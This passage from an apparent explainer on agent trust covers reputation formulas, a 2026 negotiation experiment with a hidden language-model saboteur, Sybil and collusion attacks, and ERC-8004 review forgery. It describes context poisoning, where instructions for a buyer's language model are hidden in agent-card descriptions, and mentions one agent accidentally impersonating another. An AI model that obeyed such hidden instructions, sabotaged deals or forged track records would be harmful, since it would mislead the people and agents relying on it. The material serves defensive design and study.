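A new seller starts at 0.5, where prepaying loses 30 on average. A buyer's agent that applies the rule strictly will therefore never prepay a newcomer, and if all buyers do the same, the newcomer can't build a record. One solution is a small trial job. On a job a tenth of the size, the buyer loses only 3 on average and can treat that as the price of learning about the seller.

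The formula also differs from adding up ratings, which is how eBay calculated reputations when Huynh and colleagues described it. A seller with 100 good and 20 bad ratings would have the same total as one with 80 good ratings and no bad ones. The beta formula gives them scores of 0.83 and 0.99.

A seller's behavior can change, so Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old totals by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 each time new evidence arrives. Suppose a seller does 50 careful jobs and then turns careless. Without forgetting, the buyer's agent prepays for 12 bad jobs before its trust drops below 0.8, compared with two when the factor is 0.9.

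Forgetting also limits how much trust a good seller can earn. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a new seller needs four successes rather than three to reach the threshold. With a factor of 0.5, even a seller with a perfect record can never score above 0.75, so the buyer's agent would never prepay anyone, and a designer therefore has to choose the factor and the threshold together.

### Using reports from other agents

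When the buyer's agent has little experience with a seller, it can ask others. Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the reporter's own reputation. Suppose another buyer reports eight successes and no failures. If the buyer's agent has had three good experiences and no bad ones with this reporter, the report counts as about 1.8 successes, and trust in the seller comes to 0.74. With eight good experiences instead of three, trust comes to 0.82. A report from a complete stranger has no effect on the result.

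*TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) presents a model for agents that often meet strangers and may receive inaccurate reports about them. The model also uses the beta distribution, but it calculates the agent's confidence in its estimate as well. After three successes, there is only a 42% chance that the seller's true success rate is within 0.1 of the estimate of 0.8. After 31 successes and seven failures, the estimate is again 0.8, but the chance is 90%. If confidence is below a set minimum, the agent asks other agents about the seller. It later compares their reports with its own experience and gives less weight to those that proved misleading.

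In a single purchase, this confidence makes no difference to a buyer that cares only about its average payoff, because the average payoff depends only on the estimate. The confidence matters when the buyer can look for more evidence before deciding. But Castelfranchi and Falcone note that an agent should stop looking when more evidence would improve the decision too little to justify getting it.

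FIRE, the system that Huynh and colleagues built, combines four sources of information:

- the agent's own experience of the seller
- reports from other agents that have dealt with it
- rules based on roles, such as trusting any agent that has the same owner
- references that the seller has collected from past customers and presents itself

The designers added references because the other sources can all be missing when an agent has just arrived. The seller has an incentive to keep its references ready, but also to leave out the bad ones.

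FIRE rates different aspects of a service separately, so a seller can score well on quality and badly on speed. It averages the ratings and gives recent ones more weight. For example, a designer can make a five-day-old rating count half as much as one from today. FIRE also calculates how reliable each average is, based on the amount of evidence and how closely the ratings agree.

In simulations, agents that used all four sources chose better partners than agents that used only one or two. But Huynh and colleagues assumed in these tests that agents shared their experiences willingly and honestly, which they admit is unrealistic in an open system. Huynh's thesis, *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, added a measure of each reporter's credibility. TRAVOS addresses the same problem, but it can learn which reporters to believe only after the agent has some experience of its own,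 so it is little help with a first purchase, particularly if the reports are forged.

### An experiment with a hidden saboteur

These systems calculate trust with fixed formulas. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) examined whether language-model agents can judge their partners for themselves and act on those judgments. In their framework, TASMAN, five parties negotiate over a series of projects. In one project, a delivery company wants permits for freight hubs in Chicago and must negotiate with the city's transport department, a privacy coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board.

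Each project has five issues with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible deals. Every party has private scores for the options and a private fallback. The parties take turns proposing deals for up to 15 rounds, and a deal passes if four of the five accept it, counting the proposer.

The aviation safety board is a saboteur. Its public preferences look ordinary, but its fallback, the score it gets if the talks fail, is higher than its score from any possible deal. It cannot block a deal alone, because a deal can pass with one rejection. It needs one honest party to vote no as well, even though every game contains at least seven deals that all the honest parties would prefer to their fallbacks.

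The same parties played 20 games in a row, and the researchers repeated each series ten times. Agents carried nothing from one game to the next except a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the others, which started at 0.5. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of updating the scores:

- **Beta.** The model counts each party's good and bad conduct, such as honouring a commitment or raising an unexplained new objection after others have met the old one. Ordinary code then applies the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9.
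- **Rubric.** The model calculates five set measures, such as how often a party voted against deals that failed by a single vote, and chooses how to weight them.
- **Free-form.** The model chooses its own criteria.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, all from their makers' smaller or faster lines. They ran Grok and GPT both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Their main analysis covers Gemini and Grok with reasoning. DeepSeek and GPT with reasoning reached agreement in about 95% of games without trust scores, which left little room for improvement. The models without reasoning often accepted deals worse than their fallbacks.

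By the fifth game, honest Gemini and Grok agents gave the saboteur a lower score than every other party in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the method. Over all 20 games, Gemini did best with its own criteria (about 98%) and worst with the rubric (74% to 77%), while the reverse was true for Grok (75% to 89% with its own criteria and 95.5% to 97.4% with the rubric).

The beta method came second for both models, at 89.5% to 95.4%, and Sarker and colleagues consider it the safest choice when the best method for a model is unknown. But in their fuller results, without reasoning or advice on using the scores, Grok identified the saboteur in only 74% of assessments with the beta method, compared with 93% using its own criteria.

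Identifying the least trustworthy party is easier than estimating accurately how trustworthy it is. Under the beta method, honest parties finished with scores of 0.75 to 0.80 and the saboteur with 0.42 to 0.51. These scores clearly separate the two, but a buyer's agent that required at least 0.8 would turn away most honest partners. When Grok used its own criteria without advice, it gave even the saboteur 0.62. The scores summarize conduct and don't estimate the chance of any particular action, so a designer would have to check them against actual results before using them as p.

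The free-form scores also show why an agent's definition of trust matters. The models gave most weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and almost none to obstruction. In one set of games, Grok agents playing hard bargainers, who were told to hold out for good terms, gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, while those playing more flexible parties gave it 0.31. The hard bargainers' private reasoning suggests that they often took steady rejection as a sign of reliability. An agent that always blocks a deal is predictable, but in Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms it lacks the willingness that would justify relying on it.

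### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

The scores alone did little to improve the negotiations. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a deal. The first figure in each pair is for agents that received only the scores, and the second is for agents that also received advice on using them.

| Model and honest parties | No scores | Beta | Rubric | Free-form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
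| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5 | 45.5 / 50.5 | 41.0 / 52.0 | 46.5 / 53.5 |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5 | 35.5 / 68.5 | 37.0 / 58.0 | 45.0 / 68.5 |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0 | 53.0 / 50.5 | 48.5 / 45.0 | 47.0 / 47.0 |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5 | 45.0 / 46.0 | 43.0 / 42.5 | 48.5 / 52.5 |

Without advice, no set of scores produced a statistically significant improvement. With advice, Grok reached agreement more often under every method, by up to 23 percentage points. Gemini, which formed the most accurate scores, gained at most 16 points.

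The agents needed both real information about their partners and the advice on how to use it. When they got the advice but every score was fixed at 0.5, agreement fell below the rate without scores in three of four comparisons. Random scores changed the rate by −3 to +10 points, which could be chance.

To test whether the advice had improved the scores or the agents' use of them, Sarker and colleagues gave advised Grok agents the scores that Grok had formed without advice. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66% for the beta scores, from 37% to 65% for the rubric and from 45% to 61.5% for the free-form scores. The scores had already contained the information, but the agents had not made full use of it. With two hard bargainers, the gains were only 3.5 to 8 points, too small to rule out chance.

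Sarker and colleagues call this shortfall the trust–agreement gap. They define it as the difference between the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its scores, under the best possible instructions, and the rate it does reach. Nobody can test every instruction, so the measured gains are a lower limit on the gap. Finding no gain for Gemini therefore does not show that it used its scores well.

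Many failed games contained a proposal that every honest party could have accepted, but one hard bargainer rejected it along with the saboteur. This happened in about 90% of the failed Gemini games with trust scores and two hard bargainers, and in up to 48% of Grok's. The agents' private reasoning helps explain these failures. The hard bargainer usually knew which party was the saboteur, but it noticed in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's expected no vote made its own vote decisive. Some agents instead rejected a deal because they thought the saboteur's opposition had already doomed it.

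To address this mistake, proposers were advised that a distrusted party's vote may already be lost and that, because a deal can survive only one rejection, they should satisfy everyone else. Voters were told that waiting for a persistent blocker may leave them worse off than settling with parties they trust. Grok's hard bargainers then accepted more honest offers, but Gemini's ignored or overrode their trust scores in most of their decisive rejections.

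The size of the gap probably depends on this game. The hard bargainers had explicit instructions to reject deals that barely beat their fallbacks, and the advice nearly gave away the winning strategy. DeepSeek and GPT almost always reached agreement even without scores. Sarker and colleagues also tested only one saboteur at a time and did not train any agents to use trust.

More generally, a correct estimate doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. A buyer's agent might rate a seller at 0.6 and then prepay anyway because the offer sounds reasonable. To guard against this, the designer can state the rule in the agent's instructions, or let the model judge the seller's conduct and have ordinary code compare the result with the threshold. TASMAN's beta method already splits the work between model and code when it updates the scores, but the experiment did not test a fixed rule for the decision.

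### How estimates go wrong

A short record of good work can be luck. A seller that works carefully half the time has a one in eight chance of doing three careful jobs in a row. Among 80 such sellers, about ten will do so and meet the buyer's threshold, and a buyer's agent that searches the market for perfect records will find them.

The buyer's agent may also record careless work as a success before any faults show. If a seller works carefully 70% of the time and the buyer discovers only half of the bad jobs, the recorded success rate is 85%. The agent will keep prepaying even though it loses 10 per job on average. It should wait until faults would normally have appeared before it counts a delivery as a success.

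The seller's agent may also change while keeping its name. ElSalamouny and colleagues (2009) point out that the beta model assumes each agent has a fixed probability of success. An owner who moves an agent to a cheaper language model breaks this assumption, and the old record then describes the previous model's work. Forgetting old results limits the damage, but only after some bad jobs. If the buyer's agent learns of the change, it can discount the old evidence at once. Reports from other customers raise a similar problem because some agents let each user choose the underlying model, and a record earned with one model may not apply to another.

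The hardest case is an agent that behaves well until the stakes rise. Jøsang and Ismail call reputation an asset that its owner can cash in through one large fraud. They describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying.

In the dataset sale, careless work on an ordinary job saves the seller 40, the profit from two honest jobs. On a job ten times as large, it saves 400, the profit from 20 ordinary jobs. The seller may therefore have good reason to protect its reputation on ordinary jobs but not on the large one.

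Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from more valuable transactions. If an ordinary job counts as a tenth of a large one, the seller needs 30 successes instead of three before the buyer's agent will prepay for the large job. This delays the fraud, but the seller earns 600 in honest profit in the meantime. For a large order, the buyer's agent therefore has to consider both the seller's record and what the seller would gain by being careless this time.

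## Checking that identities and track records are real

The buyer's agent calculates trust from a record attached to a name. The result is reliable only if the name still belongs to the seller that did the work and the customers who reported on it were real and independent. On an open network, a seller can violate both conditions by inventing more names.

### False identities

One party's use of many identities is usually called a Sybil attack, after John Douceur's paper *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Douceur asked whether members of a network who know each other only through messages can tell that two names belong to two different parties. One test is to send every name a hard puzzle at the same moment, since an ordinary computer can't solve many at once. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can answer for ten names. If the puzzles go out at different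 times, one computer can answer for any number of names in turn.

Asking existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs three vouchers, an attacker with three false identities can use them to admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, a network can keep out false ones only under unrealistic assumptions, such as that members have nearly equal resources.

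In the dataset sale, three good reports raise an unknown seller from 0.5 to 0.8 under the beta formula, so three fake customers are enough to get it paid in advance. A fake customer can also damage a competitor, since one false complaint lowers a seller with three good jobs from 0.8 to 0.67.

Jøsang and Ismail's rule of ignoring reports from complete strangers blocks the simplest version of this fraud. But a patient cheat can get around it by having its fake customers report truthfully on other sellers until the buyer's agent trusts them.

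### Fresh starts and what they cost honest newcomers

A seller with a bad record can also drop its name and come back as a newcomer. If names are free, the sellers that buyers most need to recognise have the most reason to do this. A seller with two good jobs and one bad one needs five more good jobs to reach the buyer's threshold, but only three under a new name. Changing names is quicker for any seller with fewer than four good jobs for every bad one.

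In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick (2001) modeled players who repeatedly meet strangers in a prisoner's dilemma and can change names whenever they like. If everyone treats newcomers as well as players with clean records, a player can defect, change its name and defect again. Cooperation can survive if established players treat newcomers badly until they have proved themselves, which Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. They showed that no other stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation, so honest newcomers have to bear some of the harm that cheats cause.

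In the dataset sale, a seller that collects 80 in advance and works carelessly makes 60. If it does this once under each name, the dues for a new name must be at least 60 to remove the profit. An honest seller pays the same 60 and needs three jobs to earn it back. That hardly matters to a seller that plans to do a hundred jobs, but one that wants to sell only twice will stay away.

As an alternative, Friedman and Resnick propose names that their holders can't replace. A trusted intermediary issues each person only one name for a given market, using a cryptographic method that keeps the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. For software agents, the limit would have to apply to the owner, because one owner can start any number of agents.

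### EigenTrust

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a method for file-sharing networks that calculates the reputations of all the agents together. Like Jøsang and Ismail's method, it discounts reports according to the reporter's reputation.

Each agent scores every other agent by subtracting its bad experiences with that agent from its good ones, counting any negative result as zero. It then divides each score by the sum of its scores, so that the resulting shares add up to 1. Suppose a market has an auditor, an honest seller and two accomplices, X and Y. The auditor has had eight good experiences with the seller and two with X. The seller has dealt only with the auditor, while X and Y praise only each other.

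| Share given by | to auditor | to seller | to X | to Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | – | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Seller | 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

All four agents start with a score of 0.25. In each round, every agent passes on its whole score according to its shares, and its new score is the sum of what it receives. In the first round, X gets 0.25 × 0.2 from the auditor and 0.25 × 1 from Y, for a total of 0.30. After four rounds, the auditor and the seller have 0.16 each, and the accomplices have 0.34 each. If the rounds continue, the accomplices end up with everything, because they receive trust from the auditor and never pass any back.

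To prevent this, EigenTrust relies on a few agents that the designer trusts beforehand. In every round, part of the score goes directly to them, whatever the ratings. If that part is a fifth and the auditor is the only such agent, then

new score = 0.8 × score received from others + 0.2 × advance trust,

where advance trust is 1 for the auditor and 0 for the rest. The scores now settle at values that depend on whom the designer trusted and whom the auditor rated.

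| Final scores | Auditor | Seller | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody trusted beforehand | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Auditor trusted | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Auditor trusted, and has never rated X | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| X trusted by mistake | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

Accomplices gain nothing by praising each other until an agent with some trust of its own rates one of them. After that, the praise helps considerably, and X would score 0.09 without its accomplice Y, about half of what it scores with Y. But adding a hundred more false names to the ring would not raise its combined score of 0.33, because the names would only divide the trust that the auditor passes to X.

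The designer can shrink the ring's share by relying more on the trusted agent. Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the accomplices' combined score to 0.125, but it also raises the auditor's own score to 0.625, which makes choosing the auditor well even more important. Kamvar and colleagues suggested choosing a network's designers and first users, who have little reason to wreck it. That is reasonable for a new network, though it puts a small central authority back into a system meant to do without one.

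A buyer's agent can't compare these scores with its threshold of 0.8 either. The scores of all agents add up to 1, so in a market of a thousand agents the average is 0.001. An agent that everyone has found careless gets zero, the same as one that nobody has met. The scores are better suited to ranking sellers or deciding how much weight to give each reporter.

### What a signed agent card proves

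Before any of these calculations, the buyer's agent has to verify the seller's identity. Many commercial agents introduce themselves through Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for communication between agents built by different companies. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file listing its name, the organisation behind it, its skills and the web addresses that accept requests. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which took over the project in August, A2A's maintainers froze version 1.0 in March 2026. That version still appears to be current, since MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list a 2 November release that targets 1.0.0.

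The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes signing a card optional, but recommends that clients check at least one signature before trusting a card. The seller's software first puts the card's contents into a standard order and spacing, so that every copy produces the same text. It then calculates a signature from that text with a private key. The buyer's agent rebuilds the text and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed a skill or a web address since the card was signed.

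A successful check shows that whoever holds the private key approved this card, but not who that is. The buyer's agent may fetch the public key from an address given in the signature, so an impostor can sign a card with its own private key, give the address of the matching public key and pass the check. To catch the impostor, the buyer's agent must already know which key or web domain belongs to the seller it wants.

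Ghumare's developer guide on the foundation's site, *A2A v1.0* (2026), therefore recommends checking the signature first and then deciding separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* describes signed cards as cryptographic identity verification, but this is accurate only for a buyer that has also made that second decision.

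Ghumare describes two attacks that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, identified. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the web address, so the work goes to the attacker. A signature prevents this if the buyer's agent knows the right key. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions for the buyer's language model in the card's descriptions. A signature doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can sign its own poisoned card.

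Signatures are still useful between agents that no authority vouches for. In July 2026, some OpenAI agents began signing messages to each other after one had accidentally impersonated another, according to *the agents used better integrity primitives*, which draws on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

A valid card doesn't prove that an agent works carefully, however. The skills on it are the seller's own claims, and a careless seller can sign them too. The signature also stays valid if the owner moves the agent to a cheaper model. A2A has no standard registry of agents, so the buyer has to look elsewhere for evidence of an agent's conduct.

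### An open registry in practice

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a public source for that evidence. They designed it for blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Their standard has three registries:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to its description.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients.
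- The Validation Registry records independent checks of an agent's work.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined how people were using the standard on three blockchains. The standard launched on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on the other two a few days later. They collected every identity and reputation event from each launch until 13 May, and found no Validation Registry operating on any of the three chains.

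| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Valid description with a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one report | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

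Most registered agents are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% have no link to a description. The percentages for services count agents that declare a service in a valid description, whether or not the service works. Just 1% of wallets (blockchain accounts) hold 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum, but this concentration alone doesn't indicate fraud. One account on Base received 6,975 identities and passed nearly all of them on to different addresses, apparently as a platform registering agents for its users.

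Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing each reviewer's wallet to the account that first put money into it, then grouping reviewers whose money came from the same account. The percentages of flagged reviewers may be too high, because unrelated customers of one currency exchange may all get their first coins from the same account.

The largest groups are harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets never did anything again. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 reports, roughly three quarters of all the feedback there, about only 312 agents.

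When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged reports, most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base had no feedback left. Among agents that still had feedback, the flagged reports had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain, so not all the reviewers were praising their own products. The patterns look as if automated programs were filling the registry, but the study doesn't establish whether anyone lost money because of the reports.

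Genuine feedback is also hard to recognise. The registry accepts reports from any address except those of the agent's owner and operators, but an owner can still report on their own agent from a new wallet. On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of reports included neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment agents there normally use.

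De Rossi and colleagues' early draft required an agent to authorise a client before the client could leave feedback. This would have stopped strangers from leaving false complaints, but a dishonest agent could have authorised only its accomplices.

### The price of three forged reports

At the median cost, three forged good reports total about 17 cents on Ethereum, 1.3 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.8 cents on Base. If the buyer's agent gave them full weight and paid in advance, the seller would earn $60 from one job done carelessly.

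The figures from Xiong and colleagues cover only the network fee for submitting feedback, not the cost of registering the seller or moving money into new wallets. A forger may not need many wallets, though, since a single reviewer can rate the same agent repeatedly, as one reviewer on Base did 1,181 times.

A single forged report can mislead a buyer's agent that relies on the registry's built-in summary, because the summary is a plain average of ratings with almost no limit on their values. The most-rated agent had 1,552 reports averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Limiting ratings to 100 prevents this, but the median agent on each blockchain would still need only one extra perfect score to pass 90.

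The standard includes a warning against averaging everyone's feedback. Buyers are supposed to choose which reviewers to count, and separate services are supposed to identify the credible ones, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. Filtering by subject doesn't solve the problem either, because some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5 and others 0 to 100 for the same kind of rating.

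The sums at risk were still small. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received 70 cents in payments, which is 259 times the cost of a forged report but too little to attract a serious criminal. Forging a track record would become more worthwhile if agents began to win larger contracts with it.

### Making forgery more expensive

Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each report to a payment or a completed task. This excludes reviewers who never bought anything, but a seller can pay itself through an accomplice and lose only the fees. If the market takes 15 from every sale of 80, three sham sales cost the seller 45. One careless job for a real buyer then earns 80 − 15 − 20 = 45 after the fee and the cost of the work, so the fraud breaks even. It becomes profitable again if the seller finds a second victim before the faults show. The same fee also reduces an honest seller's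 profit from 20 to 5.

Sham sales could also be for a cent each, so the buyer's agent has to give more weight to reports backed by larger payments. Even genuine proof of payment can be hard to connect to a seller. Of 669 reports on Base with a payment reference, 668 referred to payments into the same shared escrow account, and the transfers did not identify the agent that eventually received the money.

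They also propose a deposit that a reviewer loses if someone successfully disputes the report. Three deposits of 20 would put the whole 60 from a careless job at risk. The money would have to stay locked until faults had time to appear, and somebody would have to judge the disputes. An honest customer gains little from writing a review and may not bother if it has to put up 20 first. Sellers' deposits against careless work raise different questions because they don't depend on anyone's report.

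Independent validation avoids relying on customers. Under ERC-8004, a validator can repeat the job, with its own money at stake, or check a cryptographic or hardware proof of how the seller's agent ran. Repeating the careful cleaning would cost about 60, more than the entire gain of 40 from the sale, so the buyer could afford it only for a sample. A proof that a particular program ran on the buyer's data doesn't show that the program cleans data well. The validator could also be another accomplice, so it needs an identity that the buyer can trust. A separate proposal on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site would combine five kinds of verification into a risk score from 0 to 100.

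None of these measures stops a seller from changing its name. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for linking an agent's registrations on different blockchains, would keep penalties attached to the agent's main identity even if the agent removed and remade the links. But an owner could still abandon the main identity if a new one costs less than the penalty.

*A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system modelled on the one that manages internet domain names. A central root approves registries, the registries check and list agents, and search services called resolvers help buyers find the agents. An agent belonging to the owner of abc.com might be named abc.com.atiagent.cn, where the ending identifies the registry that checked it.

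Buyers can choose among three levels of authentication. The basic level checks the agent's certificates and secures the connection. The second adds a public log that exposes secret changes to the registration, and the third also checks that the certificate matches the domain's own records. All three verify only the agent's identity and the integrity of its registration, so a careless seller can pass them.

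The technical overhead is low: in Zhang and colleagues' prototype, registering an agent took 58 milliseconds on average and finding one took 25. Most of the expense would come from checking owners. Proof of control over a domain prevents one seller from posing as another, but a single owner can buy many domains. To limit the number of false identities, a registry would have to verify the company or person behind each one, which costs more and may exclude small sellers.

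Buyers and sellers would also come to depend on the registries and the root. Resolvers leave revoked agents out of search results, so an honest seller whose registration was revoked by mistake would lose potential customers until the registry corrected the error.

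## Setting bargaining rules under which lying does not pay

A seller's agent with a genuine identity and a good record may still lie about its costs. Suppose the buyer will pay up to 100, and the agents split the gain equally by setting the price halfway between that and the seller's declared cost. Declaring a cost of 75 instead of the true 60 raises the price from 80 to 87.5, and the buyer's agent cannot check the claim. Researchers in mechanism design, a branch of game theory, look for protocols that give agents no reason to lie like this.

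### What designers want from a protocol

Rosenschein and Zlotkin, in *Consenting Agents*, a lecture from 1993, imagine engineers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony meeting to decide how their companies' handheld organisers will schedule appointments with each other. No company can dictate how another programs its agents, but they can all adopt one protocol if they know what each candidate would lead to. They might look for five properties:

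- efficiency, so that no other agreement would be better for one agent without being worse for another
- stability, so that no company gains by giving its agent a different strategy from the recommended one
- simplicity, so that negotiating takes little computing and few messages
- no central decision-maker, whose failure would stop everything
- symmetry, so that no agent is at a disadvantage because of, say, its manufacturer

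Kraus (2001), in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, adds speed to the list. She also prefers protocols without payments, because a secure payment system takes effort to maintain.

A protocol rarely has all of these properties, and engineers may reasonably disagree about which to give up. But efficiency is hard to keep without stability, because agents that can gain by lying put effort into outguessing each other and sometimes miss deals that would have suited both.

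### Paying the winner the second price

In Rosenschein and Zlotkin's main example, a telephone collects bids from long-distance companies whenever its owner dials, and gives the call to the lowest bidder. MCI can carry the call for 18 cents a minute, AT&T for 20 and Sprint for 23. If the winner is paid the amount it bid, MCI has a reason to ask for more than 18. It might guess that no rival will bid below 22, bid 21 and lose to AT&T, even though it could have carried the call for less. The companies also spend money on making such guesses, even when the guesses are right.

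The economist William Vickrey analysed a different rule in 1961. The lowest bid still wins, but the winner receives the second-lowest bid. If MCI bids 18, it wins and gets 20. A bid of 19 would also win and get 20, and a bid of 21 would lose. A bid of 1 cent would also get 20, but if AT&T had bid 10, MCI would have to carry the call for 10. A company's bid decides whether it wins, not how much it receives, so bidding its true cost is what economists call a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do.

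The caller pays 20 cents instead of 18. Rosenschein and Zlotkin accept the extra 2 cents as the cost of getting honest bids, and expect it to shrink as more companies compete. The actual extra cost is probably lower, because MCI would bid 18 under the old rule only if it were honest. If it knew AT&T's costs, it would bid just under 20.

In the dataset sale, suppose two sellers can do careful work, one at a cost of 60 and the other at 75. Under the second-price rule, the cheaper seller wins and receives 75. If the buyer instead bargained with that seller, with the option of buying from the rival at 75, an equal split of the gain would set the price at 67.5. The buyer pays 7.5 more under the second-price rule, but its agent no longer has to know the sellers' costs or believe their claims about them.

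But the auction compares only costs, and careless work costs just 20. A seller that plans to be careless can bid 20, win and receive 60. The buyer's agent should therefore invite only sellers it already trusts enough, or use a contract that makes carelessness unprofitable. The auction also needs at least two bidders. With only one, the price has to be based on the most the buyer is willing to pay, which gives the buyer's agent a reason to lie about that amount.

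### Dividing tasks and the Nash product

Agents can also help each other by exchanging work instead of money. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) studies situations in which each agent has tasks it could do alone without interference from the others, but the agents may save effort by dividing the tasks differently. For example, two neighbours who each drive their children to school might save trips by sharing the driving.

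Formally, a task-oriented domain consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents and a cost function c, which gives the cost to a single agent of doing any set of tasks. Adding tasks never lowers the cost, and doing nothing costs nothing. If agents 1 and 2 start with the task sets T1 and T2, a deal is a new division, D1 and D2, that still includes every task. An agent's payoff is the work it saves:

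payoff of agent i = c(Ti) − c(Di).

If they fail to agree, each does its own tasks and saves nothing, so both fallbacks are 0.

Several deals may leave both agents better off. To choose among them, Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the Nash product, which is the two agents' gains over their fallbacks multiplied together, and take the deal with the largest product. The mathematician John Nash had shown that only this choice satisfies five conditions:

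- Neither agent does worse than its fallback.
- No other deal is better for one agent without being worse for the other.
- Agents in identical positions get identical payoffs.
- Measuring payoffs in cents instead of dollars makes no difference.
- Ruling out deals that the agents would not have chosen makes no difference either.

In the dataset sale, the product at price p is (100 − p)(p − 60). It is highest at a price of 80, where it equals 400, and falls to 375 at 85. If the buyer can get the work elsewhere for 75, its fallback is worth 25, so the product becomes (75 − p)(p − 60) and the best price is 67.5. Nash's conditions thus justify splitting the gain equally when payoffs are in money.

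Agents can reach Nash's bargaining solution without an arbiter. In the monotonic concession protocol, two agents make offers at the same time. In every later round, each agent either repeats its last offer or makes one that is better for the other agent. If neither concedes in a round, the talks fail. The economist Zeuthen proposed that the agent less willing to risk a breakdown should concede next, and John Harsanyi proved that agents who follow this rule reach Nash's solution.

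All this assumes that the agents know each other's tasks. When they don't, they have to declare them first, and they can lie.

### The postmen

Two agents collect letters at a post office on a circular road 8 units long, and must return there after delivering them. Agent 1 has letters for address B, 1 unit from the post office, and address F, 3 units away in the other direction. Agent 2 has one letter for address E, on the far side of the circle. Working alone, each would walk 8 units. But one trip around the circle passes all three addresses, so it makes sense for one agent to take every letter while the other stays behind. If both declare their letters honestly, they toss a coin to decide who goes, and each expects to walk 4 units.

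If agent 1 hides its letter for B, it appears to need only the 6-unit trip to F and back, so agent 2 can't expect it to accept a walk of 8. Agent 2 has to walk 8 anyway to reach E. The only efficient deal that neither would refuse is for agent 2 to take both declared letters, which leaves agent 2 no better off than working alone. Agent 1 then secretly delivers the hidden letter to B, a round trip of 2.

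This lie works because the agents can divide the work only in whole letters. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's remedy is a weighted coin that decides who delivers everything, which they call an all-or-nothing deal. Let p be the probability that agent 1 makes the whole trip. Going by the declared letters, agent 1 saves 6 − 8p on average and agent 2 saves 8 − 8(1 − p) = 8p. The two savings always add up to 6, so their product is largest when they are equal:

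6 − 8p = 8p, which gives p = 3/8.

In general, if the agents declare that their own tasks cost a and b, and doing everything costs c, agent 1 does everything with probability

p = (c + a − b) / 2c.

With honest declarations, this is (8 + 8 − 8) / 16 = 1/2, and each agent expects to walk 4. The liar's 3/8 looks better, but it still has a letter to deliver. If it makes the whole trip, it passes B on the way. If agent 2 makes the trip, agent 1 has to walk 2 units by itself. Its expected walk is therefore

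3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 3 + 1.25 = 4.25.

The lie now leaves agent 1 a quarter of a unit worse off, because it cuts the agent's average share of the joint trip by 1 but adds 1.25 of secret walking. The lie still hurts agent 2, the honest agent, who expects to walk 5 units instead of 4.

### Inventing tasks

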